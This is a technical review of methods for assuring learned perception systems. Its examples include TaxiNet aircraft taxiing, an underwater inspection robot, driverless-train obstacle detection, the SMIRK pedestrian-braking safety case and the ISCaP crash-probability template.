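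For bright light alone, the proof holds with ε = 0.01, so the probability of a failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. If any stretch may be dark, the published proof has ε = 0.306, and the bound rises to 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten. The method gives a stronger result for a simulated race car on straight track, where ε is zero and the proof covers a trip of any length.

The bounds for TaxiNet are far too weak to justify operation in the dark, but they are useful for setting the operating domain. A developer could restrict the claim to bright light and drop the error rates measured in the dark. They would then need evidence that the system recognises when the light is no longer bright enough. The proofs also cover only conditions in which someone has measured the error rates. Dusk, snow and a wet surface could each produce different rates, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual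 changes for future work.

### Scoring the table in a new environment

Peper and colleagues give each perception error a range of probabilities, which lets them check whether error rates measured in one place still apply in another. For example, TaxiNet misclassified 2,139 of 7,035 straight headings as left, an error rate with a 95% interval of about 29% to 31%.

A program uses images from the new environment to draw many plausible sets of error rates, then counts how many fit inside the old intervals. The share that fits is the validity score, written 1 − γ in the combined guarantee. For TaxiNet, dark images alone would get a very low score. In the four image categories that Watson and colleagues report, TaxiNet read a centred, straight aircraft as heading left in about 4% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

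Peper and colleagues tested the score on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint. The score was between 0.65 and 0.78 on four data sets from the familiar environment. It was 0.0000 in all ten shifted environments, where the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

This test was easy because it left out smaller shifts that could not be clearly classified, and a safety case would need the score to work for exactly those shifts. The score is also a median over all states, so it can be high even if the error rates are wrong in almost half of them. The paper uses the median because states with little data made the minimum unstable. But the states near the edge of the taxiway, which matter most for an aircraft, are rare in the data.

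Widening the intervals raises the validity score but lowers the guaranteed safety. The guarantee also depends heavily on the grid. In one comparison, dividing the area into squares of 0.5 units instead of 1.0 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A poor guarantee may therefore reflect a crude model rather than a dangerous system.

### Conformal prediction

An error table divides readings into right and wrong, but a controller may only need a bound on how far off they can be. Conformal prediction computes such a bound from measured errors. Suppose testers measure the heading error in 99 images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With at least 95% probability, the error in the next image will be no larger than the 95th in the list. A bound measured this way is a better basis for LEAP's intervals than a language model's judgement.

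Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain that the method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does need exchangeability, meaning that the old and new errors are equally likely to occur in any order. If all 99 images come from sunny mornings and the next one from a rainy evening, the bound may fail.

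Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over all images. With TaxiNet's mix of bright and dark images, a bound could hold for 99.9% of the bright ones and only 91.3% of the dark ones and still reach 95% overall. A trip also involves many readings. To be 95% sure that 40 readings all stay within their bounds, the simplest method requires 99.875% for each, which takes at least 799 calibration examples and usually gives very wide bounds.

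Geng and colleagues tighten the bounds by dividing the states into regions and calculating a separate bound for each. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a small race car, this gave a much narrower range of possible trajectories than an existing method whose bounds vary over time. TaxiNet would be a good candidate for this approach because its errors depend strongly on the heading.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the taxiing task, using 5,500 images and a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The network outputs a set of possible states, such as "centre or right, heading straight". A run-time monitor called a shield then permits only commands that are safe enough for every state in the set. If the set is large, there may be no such command, and the robot is stuck.

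The shield generally reduced failures compared with one that relied on a single estimate. When the sets had to contain the true state with 95% probability, the robot also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed even less often but got stuck so frequently that it completed fewer runs than without the method. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop and call a pilot, but the developer has to count those stops as a drawback.

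These results come from a model checker, and Scarbro and colleagues have not proved a safety guarantee for the complete system. The shield changes which states the robot visits, so the images it receives no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. They suggest recalibrating on new images collected with the shield on, but leave this for future work. Their theorem covers only robots with perfect perception that never get stuck, and even with the strictest shield setting, it allows a failure probability of up to 96% over 30 steps. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem using intervals for the perception errors.

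### Perception contracts

Conformal prediction starts from measured errors, whereas a perception contract, like goal G4 for the office robot, starts from the safety requirement. For TaxiNet, a contract might require that the network never read a right heading as left, because that mistake can make the controller turn the aircraft even further right. TaxiNet fails this contract in 10.7% of the relevant images. As Watson and colleagues point out, when a system doesn't meet its contract, the developer can work out how safe it is from an error table but not from the contract.

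A contract is more useful if it also identifies the conditions under which the network meets it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents an algorithm that narrows a contract in this way, using both data and the safety requirement. For an aircraft that lands using a camera, the result is a set of positions and environmental conditions that allow a safe landing. The analysis also showed that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. A developer could write such a finding into the operating domain.

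*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) starts from the network's output instead. The method learns a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability, and the controller accounts for every value in the set. In experiments, a quadcopter using this method landed safely on its pad, while one using the raw estimates did not.

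### A generated runway in place of the camera

A confusion matrix records error rates but not the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) includes images in the analysis by using a second network to generate them. It studies the same taxiing task with a much smaller perception network, which takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

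The generator takes the aircraft's position p, its heading θ and two numbers that represent variations such as the visibility of the centre-line dashes. It outputs a runway image, which goes into the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification tools to handle. A fixed rule computes the steering angle as −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the full range of steering angles that any generated image could cause, and a program followed every cell the aircraft might reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting points with a moderate heading error. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10° of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and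 remains there.

This is a stronger kind of result than a failure probability because it covers every image the generator can produce, even in the worst sequence. It does not cover other images. All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for future work. They also excluded the extremes of the two extra numbers because the generator produced faulty images there.

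The generator's coverage of the real images was measured by the pixel distance between each training image and the closest image the generator can make. This detects a generator that leaves out the centre-line dashes, but a small pixel difference could still greatly change the network's estimate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a more relevant comparison by plotting the perception network's estimates on images from different sources against the true state. The combined network remains a test problem for verification tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

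### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues looked for failures instead of trying to prove there were none. Boeing gave the researchers an early version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it had been trained on. They connected it to the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Because it could start up to 8 m away, the researchers gave it 10 seconds to come within that distance.

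In more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the markings.

Its poor performance on clear afternoons was more surprising, because the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the images after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

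They then gave the controller the true position and heading in the cases that had failed, the same test that Hu and colleagues later ran on COAP. Every run met the requirement, so the network had caused all of these failures.

Retraining on a wider range of simulated images raised the success rate to 82%, and a version with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway reached 86%. The share of runs that left the runway fell to 0.5%. But the specialised version did worse on the rest of the runway than the more general versions, and the aircraft still strayed by several metres at the crossing. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that this TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

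A search like this guarantees nothing about the conditions it didn't try, but it can find causes that a developer would not have thought to put in a table. A developer could then use its results to improve the probabilistic analysis, for example by measuring separate error rates for strong shadows, as Watson and colleagues did for darkness. Handling the crossing would also require changing the Markov chain, because its state doesn't include how far along the runway the aircraft is. The model therefore spreads the errors at the crossing over the entire route, although they occur one after another in the same place.

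## An underwater robot: estimating how often a classifier errs in use

TaxiNet misread far more dark images than bright ones, so its overall error rate depended on how many dark images Boeing collected. A safety case needs the error rate for the mix of images the robot will meet in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a "reliability assessment model" for estimating that rate. The researchers applied it to a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment and to a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

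### From a mission target to a permitted error rate

The underwater robot follows a route past objects such as a pipe, a gas tank and an oil barrel. It has to recognise the objects, keep a minimum distance from them and return to its docking cage. A neural network called YOLOv3 labels the objects in the camera images, and other software plans the path.

Engineers first do a hazard and operability study, in which they ask what would happen if each flow of data in the robot were late, missing or wrong. A wrong label, for example, could bring the robot too close to a pipe. They then draw a fault tree, with "loss of safe distance" at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. Given a tolerable probability for the top event, they can work down the tree and assign each component a share of that probability.

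Suppose, as an invented example, that the operator tolerates one loss of safe distance in 10,000 encounters with an object and allots half of that to wrong labels. If a sonar check prevents the harm from 99 of every 100 wrong labels, the classifier may mislabel one object in 200, or 0.5%. Without the sonar, the limit would be one in 20,000. The sonar allows an error rate 100 times higher, but only if it fails independently of the classifier. The same assumption weakened the case for redundant sensing in cars.

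The number at the top of the tree is harder to justify than the arithmetic below it. Dong and colleagues suggest setting it to match the performance of the human divers and remote operators who do this work now. But they warn that data on that performance may be lacking, and they urge the industry to collect some.

### Cells, weights and error rates

The model estimates λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next image it receives:

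λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Each term belongs to one cell, a small region of the space of possible images. Opᵢ is the probability that the next image falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. The full set of Op values is the operational profile. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every image in a cell has the same correct label. To choose the size, measure how close together examples with different labels come in the data, and make the cells smaller than that.
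2. Estimate the operational profile from images collected in use. Each image adds a little probability to its own cell and to those nearby. This step needs no labels.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by generating random variations of an image and counting how many the network mislabels. If the cell contains a labelled example, that gives the correct label. If it doesn't, the network's own majority vote decides.
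4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

With three cells and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Cell | Share of encounters | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe in clear water | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Pipe in cloudy water | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Docking cage from behind | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.82% |

This classifier misses the 0.5% target. At a clearer site, with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the same network would have an error rate of 0.28% and would meet the target.

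Real cells are much smaller than these, and each contains only near-copies of one image. Each underwater image has 196,608 values, so there are too many cells to list. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test only a random sample of cells.

### What the model found

Dong and colleagues explain the method on a toy problem, classifying points in a square. With 62,500 cells, they estimate an error rate of 0.49%. Weighting every cell equally would give 0.30%, which is too low because the errors cluster where points are common.

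The ordinary test error on this problem was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. The gap is worrying because the two figures should measure the same quantity if the data represent use, as the method assumes. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network is robust to small changes, but part of it may come from the majority vote in step 3. If the network is wrong throughout a cell with no labelled example, its answers there are all counted as right, because the vote is taken over those same answers.

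The published upper bound also looks wrong. At 97.5% confidence it is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, but the published figure matches adding 1.96 times the variance. With the variance listed, the bound should be about 0.9%. (The column labelled "variance" may really contain standard deviations, in which case the bound is right and the label is wrong.)

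On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the method and the ordinary test rank two networks in opposite orders. Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images that someone has deliberately altered to fool the network:

| Training | Test error | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

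Which network is better depends on whether small random changes like those in step 3 occur in use. A developer would have to show that they do before relying on the right-hand column.

Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate. However, its average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage it fell from 0.91 to 0.71, a serious loss for a robot that has to dock. On the wheeled robot, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs it halved. Dong and colleagues conclude that in this case the training may have made the classifier less reliable.

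All the underwater images came from a simulator, and the estimates cover only labelling. Locating objects correctly, detecting them in time and tracking them would each need a separate measure, which the team leaves for future work.

### The assumptions

Dong and colleagues list their assumptions and are frank about the weak ones:

| Assumption | What they concede |
|---|---|
| The collected images represent use | Developers often collect a balanced set, whatever the frequencies in use |
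| The data reveal how small the cells must be | This is hard to estimate and may need revising |
| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It may not in some regions, and people might have to label images there |
| All images within a cell are equally likely | Natural variation, such as lighting, may follow another pattern |
| The estimates for the cells are independent | This is "hard to justify in practice" |
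| Most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the cells | This requires fairly reliable estimates of the profile and error rates |

They single out the independence assumption, but the first assumption, about the profile, probably matters more. A wrong profile can change the result from 0.28% to 0.82%, whereas dependence between the estimates mainly affects the margin of error.

### Plain testing and the 3/n rule

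The alternative is to test the classifier on n randomly chosen encounters and count the errors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the standard starting point. If the classifier errs with probability x on each independent trial, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for x gives the 95% upper bound on x when no errors occur, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

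Supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 error-free trials, or about 47,000 trials if one error occurs. The 0.5% target requires about 600 error-free trials, but even a network with a true error rate of 0.1% would have a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600.

Plain testing still requires encounters that represent use, but it doesn't require cells, votes or artificial variations. For a target like 0.5%, obtaining 600 labelled encounters seems practical, and a reviewer would have much less to question. The cell method is more useful for finding which images cause most of the errors and for recalculating the error rate when the robot moves to a new site.

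### Video frames and retrained networks

YOLOv3 can process up to 100 images a second, so a robot could record 30,000 frames in five minutes. Successive frames are nearly identical, like the repeated photographs that TaxiNet's monitor would reject, so they would not count as 30,000 trials. Salako and Zhao describe the general pattern, in which a system's inputs drift into a region where it fails and stay there for a while.

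Suppose a network mislabels 1% of all frames, in bursts that average 1,000 frames because it gets an object wrong for the whole approach. In a model where each outcome depends on the previous one, as in Salako and Zhao's work, it has a 73% chance of labeling 30,000 consecutive frames correctly. If the frames were independent, the chance would be practically zero. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

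They also find that a clean record sometimes supports less confidence than a record with some failures. This makes sense if the failures are isolated, because isolated failures are evidence against long bursts of failures, and a clean record can't provide that evidence.

Dong and colleagues count as a trial only the frame in which an object first appears. If the robot meets six objects per mission, 30,000 trials take 5,000 missions. The six encounters in a mission share the same water and light, so they are still not fully independent.

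After retraining the network, the developer has to start counting clean trials again, because the earlier ones are evidence only about the earlier version. Salako and Zhao point to methods for giving a new system some credit for its predecessor's record if there is evidence that the new system is no worse. For a neural network, that evidence would have to come mostly from tests. The developer can save time by replaying recorded encounters through the new network, but only if nobody used those recordings to train it or to choose between versions.

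### Driverless trains and the disputed target

So far the permitted error rate has been an invented 0.5%. Driverless trains on open lines have to detect obstacles themselves, so their developers need a real rate, but the developers don't agree on what it should be. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) calls the results of existing analyses "partially diverging". Some analyses use safety integrity levels (SIL), which grade how reliably a safety function must work, and their proposals range from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The safe.trAIn project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.

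Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply SIL 3 to slow freight trains, which allows fewer than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours. They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. On that assumption, the two numerical targets compare as follows:

| Target | Permitted misses per hour | Clean trials needed |
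|---|---|---|
| 1% failure on demand | 1 in 1,200 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million |

The 1% target is about 8,000 times looser than SIL 3. This gap also depends on how common obstacles are. If obstacles were a thousand times rarer, it would be only about eightfold.

Gleirscher and colleagues aim to meet the strict target with six camera channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles. The train fails to react only if all six miss the same obstacle, which happens about once in 3 billion hours if their errors are independent. But the system would fall short of the target if all six missed just one obstacle in 800,000. They propose a statistical test of independence, based on which pixels each channel relies on, but detecting a shared failure that rare would take millions of images.

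They also look for a way to test a single network with less effort. They group obstacle images that the network treats alike and draw samples until every group has appeared, with extra draws to reveal any group that the network overlooks. The 3/n rule still applies, so testers need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing an overlooked kind that makes up one in 10,000 obstacles.

Another option is to require the system to do as well as a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU rules allow comparison with a proven system that has similar functions, and argue that a driver can serve as that system. But it is hard to find out how well drivers do. Thomas and Conrad report that simplistic approaches assume one human error per 1,000 hours, which would set a comparatively demanding target. But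 accident data cited by Tagiew and Balaji suggest that drivers can avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility, and 12% in all conditions.

A driver may see a person on the track and still hit them, so the 28% collision figure should not be read as a detection rate. In German field tests, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night, but a train braking at 1 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 386 metres to stop. The collision figure would not justify a classifier that missed most obstacles.

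Data on detection alone are scarce. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, proposed a way to score obstacle detection on trains and knew of no earlier proposal. Tagiew and Balaji have since published 711 measurements, taken in two simulators, from 43 drivers who sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or near the track. The data include reaction times and distances, but the cleaned version omits how many cubes the drivers missed, the figure most needed to set a target for missed obstacles.

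### Updating confidence during operation

Evidence gathered before deployment can go out of date. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to revise the confidence in a claim while the system runs. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator.

Subjective logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are:

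- Belief: r/(r + s + 2)
- Disbelief: s/(r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty: 2/(r + s + 2)

Before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method pools the new evidence with the old and then, as a penalty for any failures, moves some of the belief to disbelief. Without this penalty, eight good frames and two bad ones would lower the original belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The penalty makes the belief value useful as an alarm, but it also means that a belief of 0.9 is not a 90% probability that the claim is true.

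Herd and colleagues present three simulated scenarios. Repeated failures reduced belief, and a run without failures raised it. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it provided few frames. In one of these scenarios, the network missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief fell promptly and then recovered slowly. Herd and colleagues don't test whether the updated confidence matches the network's actual error rate.

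The monitor also counts too many frames as successes. A frame in which the network misses four of ten cones still raises confidence, although the original claim rests on finding about 96% of cones. Frames without any cones count as successes too, so confidence in the cone detector would gradually rise on an empty road. The method treats successive groups of frames as independent, which Herd and colleagues plan to change. It also takes the true number of cones from the simulator, and a real vehicle has no source for that number.

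An underwater robot has the same problem, since nobody is there to confirm its labels. It can still update its operational profile, because that takes only unlabelled images. Dong and colleagues suggest doing this during operation and using a detector for sudden changes. If the water at the clearer site in the three-cell example turned as cloudy as at the first site, and the other shares changed to match, the estimated error rate would rise from 0.28% to 0.82%. The operator would then know, without anyone having checked a label, that the robot no longer met its 0.5% target.

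## A complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

An error rate is only one item of evidence in a safety case. The developer also has to justify the permitted rate, the training data and the way the rest of the system uses the network's output. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case covering all of this for the learned detector in SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. The team also released the code and 185 GB of images, so outsiders can check the argument against the data. Doing so reveals a problem that the paper doesn't mention.

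### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK supports a human driver on country roads, and its only action is to brake at full power. It works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is less than 4 seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
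3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules reject physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the result passes, SMIRK brakes.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Because it was trained on pictures of pedestrians, it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. The software rejects the object if the average squared difference between the rebuilt picture and the original is above 0.004.

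This run-time monitor is switched off for objects closer than 10 m, where it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object whatever later images show, and leaves the braking to the driver.

The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The simulated road has a single lane and clear markings, with green fields on both sides and the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, who is always upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

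### Scope and requirements

Borg and colleagues built the case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, with a claim at the top and blanks for the developer's evidence. Even for SMIRK's tiny domain, the completed case refers to 34 documents, data sets and other items.

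In the scoping stage, the claim is that the learned component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. SMIRK's evidence consists of descriptions of the system and its domain, plus a workshop in which the project partners analysed the hazards. The two hazards they identified were missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake.

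That rating is the weak point of this stage. It is more reasonable than Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe, since SMIRK's driver is driving the car. But automatic emergency braking is most useful when the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, and then the driver can't compensate if the detector misses the pedestrian too. AMLAS doesn't test the rating, because it takes the allocated requirements as given.

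In the requirements stage, the developer claims that the network's requirements are a valid translation of the system's requirements. SMIRK's system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned this into numerical limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Their evidence is a formal inspection in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately and then compared their findings.

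The inspection can catch ambiguous or missing requirements, but it doesn't show that the numerical limits are strict enough. Borg and colleagues adapted most of these limits from earlier research, and one, finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked the 4-second limit against the car's braking distances but did no similar calculation for the error rates.

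### Data and training

The claim at the data stage is that the data are good enough to develop and test the network. Under AMLAS, this means the data should be relevant to the operating domain, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. SMIRK's labels are accurate because the simulator can identify exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian. To check the other three criteria, Borg and colleagues reviewed the scripts that generate the images, plotted the pedestrians' distances and positions, and compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident statistics.

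They simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians, but used only eight human figures:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

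Using different figures for training and testing makes the tests more trustworthy, because the network can't pass them by memorising a figure. But it also meant that the network was trained on three adults and no children or construction workers. With more figures, the developers could have included children and workers in both sets.

The safety case is even weaker on the objects that SMIRK should ignore. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the data contain no dogs, bins or road signs. The data do include pyramids, but rejecting those is poor evidence that SMIRK would reject a deer.

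For the learning stage, the claim is that the team developed the network appropriately. The evidence is a development log and the results on the internal test data. The log records, for example, that the team chose this version of YOLOv5 for its balance of speed and accuracy, trained it from scratch, and kept images from the same video together when dividing the development data. A reviewer can use the log to question each choice, but not to find out what the network learned.

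### Results on figures the network had never seen

In the verification stage, the developer claims that the network meets its requirements on data that was not used to develop it. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network tested it on 208,884 images. Some requirements depend on how well the network's box fits around a pedestrian. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by this box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. A box that fits a real pedestrian badly can therefore count as a false positive.

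| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five consecutive images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

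That conclusion depends on the autoencoder, because the detector alone produces twice as many false positives as the limit allows. About half of these were pyramids, and most of the rest were distant children with badly fitting boxes. The results in the last row also use a limit of 3%, but the written requirement is that 99% of such groups have at most one miss, which would permit only 1%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK fails this stricter limit.

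Within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives but caused 2,762 additional misses. The results had looked much better on the internal test data, where it removed 431 false positives and caused only 20 additional misses.

According to the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker, all within 50 m. The data contain about 29,000 images of him within that distance, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues don't report this figure. They singled out children as the most difficult group, but the miss rate for children within 50 m was only 0.81%. The autoencoder probably rejected the worker because his clothes were unlike anything in its training data. If so, it worked as intended, but SMIRK still missed a real pedestrian.

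Pedestrians at the edge of the image are another weak subset. Only 1,031 images show them, too few to affect the overall rate much, but SMIRK missed them in 22% of those images. The counts suggest that they were the only pedestrians within 50 m that the detector missed on its own. Borg and colleagues list this weakness in a log of known errors.

### Putting the detector in the car

In the deployment stage, the safety case claims that the requirements still hold when the network runs as part of the whole system, and will continue to hold in use. The team tested SMIRK in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a child, occurred at least once. Another 13 scenarios had a shape in place of the pedestrian. The team then repeated the scenarios, randomly changing the distances, speeds and angles by up to 10%.

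SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios it braked at the first opportunity, but in two of them the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started only 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the collision. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK begins to brake.

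Only four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker. If SMIRK had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each scenario, it would still pass all four about two-thirds of the time. The tests are also limited because the same simulator produced both them and the training images, and it gave every pedestrian the same radar signature.

Borg and colleagues rely on the autoencoder to keep the system safe in use by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Paterson and colleagues recommend also monitoring whether the requirements are still suitable. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

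### Which misses cause a crash

SMIRK's miss rate per image doesn't determine how often the car would hit someone, because errors with different consequences each count as one miss. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds them in the next, SMIRK brakes a tenth of a second late, which usually matters little. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects the pedestrian in the first image, SMIRK never brakes for them.

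All the additional misses occurred within 50 m, so their effect depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at 70 km/h is 78 m from a standing worker when the 4 seconds begin, so it would probably brake before he was close enough to be rejected. Below 45 km/h, the first image already shows him within 50 m, so a wrong rejection is much more likely to prevent braking.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that safety cases for automated driving generally don't connect the detector's performance to the vehicle's safety. A safety case may make a top-level claim about crashes per million miles and a low-level claim that the detector finds 87% of traffic lights, with no calculation linking the two. The gap persists in Paterson and colleagues' example of a car that has to detect stop signs. They explain that the permitted error rate depends on the frame rate, the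 braking distance and how the car combines successive images, but then require correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m without showing how the 95% follows from these factors.

Salay and colleagues fill the gap with a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception). It starts from the probability that a perception error causes a crash and divides this among dangerous patterns of errors. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would be dangerous in it. The probability of a crash from one pattern is the product of three terms:

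P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The second term depends most on the detector. ISCaP divides it by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes, and relates it to the error rate in single frames, which developers can measure on labelled data. They can also work backwards from a tolerable crash rate to the detector's allowable error rate.

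### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car and fails to detect it. The moving car starts at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) and brakes gently at 2.01 m/s² to stop 4 m short of the other car. Its lidar produces 10 frames a second.

If the software loses track of the stopped car, it may stop braking and even accelerate. The worst moment for this is 19.65 m before the stopped car, when the moving car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² takes 15.4 m, so any longer interruption in detection causes a crash.

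An interruption of 0.48 seconds takes five frames. It begins only after the detector has missed the car in nine consecutive frames, because the tracking software keeps tracking the car until then. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the whole approach.

To estimate how likely this is, Salay and colleagues tested a lidar detector called PointPillars on recordings from a German city. If the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of 14 or more. They used the upper ends of 99% confidence intervals for the miss rates:

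| Scene | Frames tested | Miss rate | Upper bound | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total. Weighting the two rows gives a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues assume that every such sequence ends in a crash, although many would be harmless because the misses would be spread out.

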